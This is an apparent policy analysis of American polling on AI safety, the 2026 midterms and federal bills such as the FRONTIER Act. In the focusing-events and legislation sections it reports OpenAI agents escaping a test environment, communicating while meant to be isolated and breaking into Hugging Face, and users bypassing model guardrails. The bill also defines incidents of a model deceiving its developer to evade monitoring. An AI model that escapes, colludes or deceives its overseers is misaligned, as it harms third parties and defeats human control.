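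Americans consistently choose safety over speed when a survey question asks them to pick between the two. Gallup ran a survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to lead in AI. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred the fastest possible development, even with fewer rules. Maintaining the rules was the choice of 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans.

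In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 percent must have wanted both safety rules and an American lead. Like Quinnipiac, Gallup did not ask which of the two they would give up.

Fox News came closer to asking that in December 2025, when it named China in the question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 80 percent of registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage AI's risks, while about 20 percent favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This is some evidence that support for caution survives a mention of China. But "careful" is an attractive word, and the question did not attach any rule to it. When the same voters said who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent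 Congress. Evidently, many people who want caution do not want Congress to oversee AI.

None of these questions includes an estimate of how much slower AI would develop or how far ahead China would get. An opponent's advertisement could describe a specific loss, such as a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese military advantage. In the institute's survey, 71 percent of voters ranked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic edge above giving developers freedom to innovate. A campaign against restrictions would therefore probably do better to talk about national security than about innovation.

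### A randomised test of priorities

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three on each of AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Before each set of three, respondents read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

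Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately. The main measure is the marginal mean, the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose:

MM = E[Y | X = l],

where Y is 1 if the respondent chose the proposal and 0 otherwise, and l is the value of the feature X, such as "safety". If respondents ignored the feature, both of its marginal means would be 0.5. Across all countries, the marginal mean for safety was 12 percentage points higher than the one for innovation, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features.

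The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same objective, so the objective could not affect the choice. If the safety proposal wins with probability p in the other 57 percent, the gap is 0.57 × (2p − 1), which equals 0.12 when p is about 0.61. So when one proposal emphasised safety and the other innovation, the safety proposal won about 61 percent of the time. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than Gallup's 80 to 9, perhaps because people had other features to weigh and some hardly read the proposals.

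Some answers were careless. Respondents chose whichever proposal came first 56 percent of the time, although the order carried no information, and 44 percent of the American sample failed an attention check that told them to tick two particular news sources. Random assignment keeps these habits from biasing the results towards safety, and across the seven countries the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. The random answerers Converse described were therefore present, but they made a real preference look weaker than it was.

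American respondents, like those in Britain and Germany, had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred that government, rather than technology firms, set the rules, but had no clear preference between national and international regulation, much like the voters in the Fox News poll. Left-right ideology had little effect on any of these preferences across the full sample.

The experiment may also help explain why lawmakers might differ from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, while their preference for government over private rules was 8.6 points stronger. The comparison was exploratory, and the elite respondents were well-off members of the public, not politicians. Nationality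 may explain some of the difference, because high earners made up 48 percent of the Indian sample but 13 percent of the American one, and Indians had one of the weakest preferences for safety.

The results apply only indirectly to frontier models, because none of the proposals in the experiment would have restricted capabilities. The experiment shows that people put safety ahead of innovation even when they have other things to consider, but it can't show how much restriction they would support.

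### Whether Republicans follow Trump

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about where its supporters should stand. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people to examine whether voters choose politicians who share their policy views or adopt the views of politicians they already like. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Few voters who learned of this disagreement changed candidates because of it. More often they adopted the position of the candidate they already supported.

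If AI follows this pattern, the agreement between the parties could disappear once their leaders take clear, opposing positions. A possible test came in September 2026, when President Trump dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax". Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) provides the best before-and-after evidence. In September, 47 percent of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 48 percent unfavourably. By 1–5 October the figures were 54 and 39 percent, a 16-point rise in net favourability.

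Trump may have caused some of this rise, but the evidence is weak. If each survey reached about 350 Republicans, sampling error alone could move the net figure by up to 14 points. Net favourability among all Americans rose by 10 points over the same weeks. Republicans had been slightly more favourable in December 2025 than they were in October, so their favourability may have been unusually low in September, after several AI leaders publicly called for a slowdown. People can like AI more and still want the government to regulate it.

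Republican support for regulation and caution seems to have survived the remarks. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, 73 percent of Republicans prioritised safety in AI and 18 percent innovation. In the later Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC polls, majorities of Republicans still wanted stricter regulation and thought AI was developing too quickly. Democrats and Republicans differed more on how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll on 18–21 September.

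The effect may have been limited partly because many Republicans did not know where Trump stood. In *Trump and AI*, 42 percent of them thought he put innovation first, 28 percent thought he put safety first and 30 percent weren't sure. They approved of his performance as president by 77 percent to 23, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent had no opinion on it. Republicans were also hearing a different message from others in the party. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Republicans with no opinion of Trump's record on AI are the most likely to follow him if he repeats his position and the rest of the party adopts it.

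Capability restrictions are probably more exposed to this risk than testing is. In the toplines of the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans preferred the temporary ban to no regulation, a difference of 17 points. Support for mandatory testing before release was 72 percent in both parties. The institute nevertheless called the survey's partisan differences negligible and put the largest at 11 points, on export controls.

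Party cues can also raise support for rules. In May 2026, ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, told 750 Republican voters in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) that Trump was considering government tests of advanced AI before release. Seventy-seven percent supported the plan, 47 percent of them strongly. No comparison group read the same question without Trump's name, so the poll doesn't show how much his name raised support. Still, when the AI Policy Institute described the federal government's existing work on testing, 65 percent of Republicans supported it, compared with 56 percent of Democrats. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) finds that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Some people seem to judge a rule partly by who would enforce it, and Republican support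 for federal testing might weaken under a Democratic president.

Repeating the same survey questions would better measure Trump's influence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a baseline. It reports, by party, a probability panel's answers to the same core questions in February–March and June–July 2026. Both rounds ended before Trump's remarks, so a third could show whether Republicans and Democrats have since moved apart.

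## How much voters care about AI

Support for limits on AI can survive objections and party cues and still decide very few votes. After the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet exit polls cited in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The two results are compatible because Cygnal's respondents chose from a list of issues, while exit-poll respondents judged data centres separately, and people can resent a data centre without thinking much about AI.

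### Why measures of salience disagree

Gallup (2026) regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, so the results show what was already on their minds. But the question combines how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is, as the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in 2005. Someone may care deeply about national defence and not mention it because it seems to be going well. Someone who fears losing work to AI may also answer "jobs", so the results can miss some concern about AI.

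In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, no more than 1 percent of respondents from April to September 2026 named the advancement of computers and technology, the category closest to AI. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters a similar question on 10–12 October, and inflation was the most common answer, at 22 percent. The poll had no category for AI, and only 2 percent of answers fitted none of its categories.

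A list of issues can remind people of AI, but the result depends on which issues are listed and how many each person may pick. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) shows that the firm offered likely voters eight midterm issues in February, and AI was not among them. In an October NBC News poll discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), 3 percent of voters chose AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Navigator, a progressive polling project, lets people pick five priorities for the president and Congress, and 21 percent included AI that month. A voter whose fifth concern was AI could pick it in Navigator's poll but would choose something else in NBC's.

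Pollsters can also ask about each issue separately. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35 percent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The figures were 85 percent for the economy, 84 for the cost of living, 69 for health care and 64 for the Iran war. These five figures total 337 percent, so the average respondent chose more than three of the five issues. Responses to this kind of question can show who doesn't care about AI at all, but not who would put it ahead of prices.

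Gallup's October ratings are stricter because they count only "extremely important" answers. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest. The economy and health care each reached 50 percent, according to a Chinese report on the poll, 每经网's *最新民调：美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高* (2026). Data-centre construction reached 30 percent, which is high for an issue that very few people mention when they can name only one.

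Simple comparisons in exit polls can't show how many votes an issue will change, which is what a candidate most wants to know. In Ohio, CBS News (2026) found that opponents of local data centres voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 75 percent of Democratic voters and 44 percent of Republican voters disliked elected officials who support building data centres in their area. Suppose 100 Democratic voters and 100 Republican voters all vote for their own party. Of the 119 who dislike such officials, 75, or 63 percent, vote Democratic, even though the issue has changed no votes.

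A better estimate would compare voters who share a party and a view of the economy but disagree about data centres. The available evidence suggests that voters usually put party ahead of their views on data centres. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still predominantly voted Republican. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so voters had little to choose between. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races were keener to use the issue.

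### Attention to AI from 2023 to the midterms

Concern about AI rose in 2023, but that did not make AI a political priority. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that only 7 percent of Americans put AI among their top five priorities, a share that then tripled in ten months.

| When | What people did | Subject | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Chose five priorities for the president and Congress | AI | 7% | Navigator Research |
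| August 2026 | The same | AI | 11% | Navigator Research |
| September 2026 | The same | AI | 16% | Navigator Research |
| October 2026 | The same | AI | 21% | Navigator Research |
| April to September 2026 | Named the country's most important problem | Computers and technology | 1% or less | Gallup |
| October 2026 | Chose the country's most important issue | AI data centres | 3% | Reason |
| October 2026 | Said which issues were among the most important for their vote | AI | 35% | EconoTimes |
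| October 2026 | Rated issues "extremely important" to their vote | Data-centre construction | 30% | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | Said what drove their vote | AI | 1% | Mills |
| November 2026 | Said whether data centres were a factor in their vote | AI data centres | Over half | CBS News |

If each Navigator survey had about 1,000 respondents, sampling error could explain a monthly change of roughly 3 points, so the two 5-point rises in the autumn are probably real. Support for more regulation of AI changed much less over the same period than how much people cared about the issue. In October, 66 percent wanted more regulation, up 6 points since December.

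By October, AI was level with crime and taxes as a priority, but far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent). Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that only 6 percent of senior congressional staffers surveyed in April expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, so the staffers were more accurate than Navigator's trend might suggest.

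Cygnal's figure also allows a rough estimate of how much AI alone could have changed the results. If the 1 percent who voted on AI had all switched from Republicans to Democrats, the margin between the parties would have moved by 2 points, enough to decide a few close seats. Voters for whom AI was a lesser consideration could have added to this shift, but nobody has measured how many did.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 were focusing events

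A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed incident that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland adds that such events are rare and harmful, and that the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time.

Two events in 2026 may have made voters care more about AI. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. That month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce such risks, reported a surge in public attention to them.

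The break-in fits Birkland's definition better, because it was an actual attack and the resignation was only a warning. But judging by the polls, the break-in played a small role at most. Navigator's figure rose by 4 points between December and August, and some of that rise may have come before the attack. The figure then rose by 5 points in each of the next two months. Some of the September rise could be a delayed response to the break-in, since METR did not publish its findings until August.

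The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to isolate, because AI leaders' calls for a slowdown and Trump's "hoax" remark came in the same weeks. Trump also held a summit with industry leaders at the end of September, as Mousicos reports. The midterm campaign was under way too, with $311 million spent on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Monthly polls can't separate the effects of these events. Daily counts of news stories or web searches could come closer, because they would show whether attention jumped on the day of the resignation or was already climbing.

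Answers to open-ended questions rule out a very large jump in AI's importance to voters. In October 2001, a month after the 11 September attacks, nearly half of Gallup's respondents named terrorism as the country's most important problem. No more than 1 percent named technology in Gallup's surveys from July to September 2026, and The Economist/YouGov's October poll, taken after Coxon's resignation, still had no category for AI. The year's events seem to have raised AI among many people's secondary concerns but made it the top concern for few.

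### What people have in mind

Navigator asked respondents to choose their two greatest concerns about AI. Forty-four percent chose its effect on safety and security, 35 percent its effect on the economy and 35 percent its effect on society. The first category included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the 44 percent figure does not separate people worried about scams from those worried about extinction.

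If people who prioritise AI have the same concerns as everyone else, about 9 percent of Americans (0.21 × 0.44) both rank AI among their top five issues and put safety among their top two worries about it. An even smaller share would be worried mainly about humans losing control of AI. The 9 percent estimate could be too low, because people who fear a catastrophe have a reason to prioritise AI.

Fear for jobs is often part of a wider unease about the economy. Among people who felt uneasy about their own finances or negative about the national economy, 49 percent were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 percent of those who felt confident. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a post-election panel that young union members in Michigan worried about the careers they were just starting. He thought voters were angry more because the world seemed to be "spinning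 faster and less and less in their control" (quoted by Mills) than because of any particular use of AI. AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system's operators can no longer correct or stop it, so answers to poll questions about "control" may reflect both fears.

The main worry about data centres is electricity prices. In a Hart Research survey commissioned or cited by the advocacy group Climate Power, battleground voters blamed AI data centres for worsening energy prices more than anything else, including oil and gas companies and Trump. Environmental concern has grown too. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

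There is less evidence that worry about children makes AI a voting issue. Navigator found that 46 percent of mothers were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 percent of fathers. But so were 45 percent of all women and 34 percent of all men, so most of the gap between mothers and fathers reflects the broader gap between women and men. Some parents' worries probably fall under Navigator's "society" category, which covered students failing to develop skills, fake content, and dependence on AI.

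Lawmakers can address many of these concerns without limiting any model. Climate Power urged the incoming Democratic majority in Congress to make technology companies pay for their own power and grid connections, run new data centres on new clean energy, and give communities a say over projects. Congress could do all of this and leave the rules for frontier models at step 0. A licensing system for frontier models would not directly lower electricity bills. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests by Mills's count, but the results did not show what voters wanted done about the models themselves.

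The two are partly connected. Companies train frontier models in data centres, so enough local bans would slow development, though companies could still build in places that want the investment. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Politicians who already want to restrict frontier models could draw on that anger, but others could satisfy much of it with a bill about electricity prices.

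### Which party has the advantage

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI among 1,074 likely voters. Quinnipiac's poll that month also showed Democrats ahead, but AP-NORC's, which offered "neither" as an answer, did not.

Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found no advantage for either party on AI policy in July, when 22 percent of adults agreed with the Democrats, 23 percent with the Republicans and 51 percent with neither. Pew asked about 12 policy areas, and on each of the other 11, at most 33 percent chose neither party. Evidently many people had no clear idea what either party stood for on AI, or disliked what they knew.

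The Democratic lead in the other polls may have had little to do with AI. Around the same time, Rasmussen Reports also had the Democrats ahead on national security and ahead by 8 points in its midterm forecast. When the president is unpopular, many midterm voters will prefer the other party on almost any subject. If general preference for the Democrats also accounted for about 8 points in Quinnipiac's poll, only about 5 points of their 13-point lead on AI would be specific to the issue.

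Democrats may have gained more from data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS reports that voters in battleground districts favoured them on AI data centres by 21 points in the Hart Research survey, whereas neither party had led on the issue in August. The figure needs some caution because Climate Power, which released the results, campaigns for clean energy. Still, PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all run on hard-line positions against data centres. Democrats were winning across the country, so we can't tell from these victories how much those positions helped.

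### Whether the interest will last

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many domestic problems follows a cycle of five stages:

1. The problem exists and experts worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm people, who become confident that society can solve the problem.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost, including to themselves.
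4. They grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes their attention.
5. Interest settles at a low level, with occasional revivals, though usually higher than before the cycle began.

Downs thought a burst of public interest could be useful even if it faded, because laws and agencies created during it can keep working long afterward.

In the autumn of 2026, AI looks most like an issue in the second stage of Downs's cycle, except that few Americans seem confident of a solution. Downs thought attention fades most easily when a problem hurts a minority, when its causes also benefit many people or a powerful few, and when it stops being exciting. Job losses from AI might hurt only a minority, and AI clearly has beneficiaries, since many people use it and a few companies profit greatly from it. Whether it will stop being exciting is less certain, because new models and incidents keep it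 in the news.

Some worries about AI may also last longer than others. People see their electricity bills every month, but most never experience loss of control over AI directly, so interest in that risk probably depends more on new incidents. Attention to data centres could therefore outlast attention to limits on frontier models, unless lawmakers bring electricity bills down first.

If Navigator keeps asking its question, the results could show whether interest in AI lasts. With about 1,000 respondents, a drop from 21 to 17 percent would be larger than chance alone would usually produce. A drop of that size in early 2027, without campaign advertising or a new incident, would suggest that the autumn's interest had depended on events. If the figure stayed near 20 percent through several quiet months, the interest would look more durable. But respondents can choose only five priorities, so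 AI's figure could also rise because the war in Iran ended, or fall because a recession began, without anyone changing their mind about AI.

A rise in the share of respondents who name AI in answer to Gallup's open question would be stronger evidence, because nobody prompts them to think of it. Even 3 or 4 percent, sustained for several months, would mean that a group of voters considered AI their main concern. Pollsters would still need to ask those voters what they wanted done, since people who want cheaper electricity and people who want a halt to more powerful models could both answer "AI".

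## What Washington has considered, from 2025 to the end of 2026

For most of 2025, Congress argued more about whether to let states regulate AI than about how to regulate it. Detailed proposals for federal rules on frontier models came only in mid-2026. The main bipartisan bills would require companies to publish safety plans, allow outside checks and, in an emergency, obey an order to suspend a model. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

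### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025, the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause set no federal rules to replace those laws, so it would have moved the country towards step 0 on the scale of restriction. Republicans put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. Senate rules require every clause in such a bill to have a real effect on the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

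The plan failed when Cruz lost the support of a fellow Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She had agreed with him on a five-year version but then proposed deleting the clause. The Senate deleted it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted for deletion once he had no majority, and other supporters had little to gain from voting to keep a clause that would be deleted anyway. The vote does suggest that he could not find 50 senators for a ban that offered nothing in place of the state laws.

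The technology site Built In reports that Cruz proposed a SANDBOX Act, which would let companies test and launch AI products without some federal regulations. It also reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was among the Republican leaders who wanted to revive federal preemption of state AI laws. They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025.

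Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered inconsistent with federal policy. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

The order did not cancel any state laws, because a president cannot do that. To block one, federal lawyers have to persuade a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. Federal agencies have lost similar cases. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* cites a 2016 appeals court decision that overturned a federal attempt to override North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-run broadband networks.

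In March 2026, the White House went to Congress again, with a legislative framework that called for broad preemption of state AI laws and a "light-touch" approach relying on existing agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). The framework still would not restrict the development of frontier models.

Shortly before, Blackburn had released a draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The acronym includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", so the senator who had removed the ban on state laws was now offering preemption as part of a larger deal. Her *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* lists regular risk assessments and a duty of care requiring developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. A duty of care usually works through lawsuits after someone has been hurt, so it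 has no clear place on the scale. Risk assessments that a company does on itself are close to step 1.

### Voluntary tests and an export licence

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary testing explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

According to Mills, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in the same month requiring export licences for the company's Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found that users could bypass the models' safety guardrails. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves.

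An export licence is a step 3 rule for customers abroad, but it does not apply to releases at home. The letter shows that officials can already withhold a model from part of its market without a new statute. It does not create a licensing system, because it covers only particular models from one company and officials could withdraw the requirement as easily as they imposed it.

### From a 300-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

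Two days after Trump's order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Members circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft ran to nearly 300 pages and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models.

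Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would have overridden certain state laws for three years. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop models, but not how people deploy and use them. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part on its own as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The new bill resulted mostly from comments on the June draft, although OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its models had escaped a testing environment. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors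 dropped the sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research, and narrowed preemption to three subjects.

They also removed its three-year limit, so the July bill would override fewer state laws but would do so permanently.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below. The thresholds set in dollars apply to the combined amounts for a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

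| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through a yearly outside audit; register with the government |
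| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would reach it in 116 days. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

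The money thresholds leave a gap because a company must exceed both. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion in three years on building one system, but had sold almost nothing, would fall in the lowest tier however capable that system was. It would have no duty to publish a safety framework or admit an auditor.

The computing threshold may also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so a dangerous model might one day fall below 10²⁶ operations. The official in charge of the law could raise any of the thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them.

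### Frameworks, audits and licensed verifiers

The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The definition does not cover lost jobs, higher electricity bills or harm to children's schooling.

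Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify such risks, what results would count as too dangerous, how they protect model weights from theft, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would set the framework's minimum contents by regulation. This goes beyond step 1 because a company that broke its published promises would be breaking the law.

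Each year, an auditor with no financial interest in a large developer would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. For the very large developers, an independent verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, stresses in its account of the bill that the auditor needs only basic competence, while the verifier needs a federal licence.

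The verifier's work would follow a fixed cycle:

1. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Commerce Department on any failings and recommends corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes in writing what it has done or will do about them.
3. Within seven more days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion and publishes a redacted copy of the report itself.

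The bill's weakness is that it lists no penalty for a developer that cooperates on time but then declines to make the recommended changes. It does set one for refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government. Regulations might close this gap, because the Commerce Department would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Otherwise the developer would face bad publicity, much as at step 2 of the scale.

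Verifiers would ask whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the probability and size of each. If verifiers read this as a comparison of expected values, a model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Many of the voters who told pollsters that companies should first demonstrate control over AI would probably not call such a model safe.

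Verifiers might also be lenient because the developer chooses and hires them. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and annual reports on verifiers' independence by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and proposed an adequate remedy. But it could hardly ever be sued, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

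### Incident reports, fines and timing

All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. These include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have to inform law enforcement within 24 hours. OpenAI might well have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, even though they did nothing on the scale of 50 deaths.

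A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. The federal attorney general could bring cases, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, or about 11 percent of average yearly spending for a company that spent $10 billion over three years. The share would be much smaller for the richest developers.

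The bill's registration requirement is a disclosure rule rather than a licence, because it gives officials no grounds to refuse a filing over a model's safety. A large developer could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing, but the filing consists of names, addresses, owners and contact details, plus a fee.

The bill's requirements would take effect slowly. If it had become law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 30 June to write its main regulations, and developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government first licensed one that could take on a client. If the government issued that license at the end of 2027, the requirement would begin at the end of 2028.

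### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 is the only part of the Act that restricts capability. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending". An order would also cover modified copies and new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

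The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without advance notice if there was no time for it. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing and rule within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed any number of times, but each renewal would need a fresh finding. A company that disobeyed would risk a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

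These penalties are severe, but the FRONTIER Act would not make companies wait for officials to approve a model, as a licensing law would. A company could release its model on the day it published its report, and officials would then have to discover any danger and prove it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that this leaves the first decision with companies that have a strong incentive to release, though it credits the bill with providing a way to halt deployment.

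Officials would often act late, but they would have some warning. A verifier that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Act also covers internal use, so an order could in principle come before a model's release. Much would depend on whether the Commerce Department had enough experts to judge the evidence, and its current testing centre is small.

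The section would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other legal authority to limit a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would not affect actions taken for other reasons, so an export letter like the one Anthropic received might still be allowed if officials justified it by ordinary national security concerns, but not if they relied on a danger of imminent catastrophe.

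### What the states would give up

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes preemption as matching the functions the federal law would take over. States could not impose new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and verification, or report incidents. They could still protect minors, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and pass general laws that do not single out AI developers. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether laws already in force would be preempted, but the summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

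The federal audit requirement and the ban on state audits match less closely than the summary suggests. The requirement would apply only to large developers, while the ban would protect every company that builds an AI model. The hypothetical laboratory with $12 billion of spending and no sales would be exempt from the federal audit, and no state could require one.

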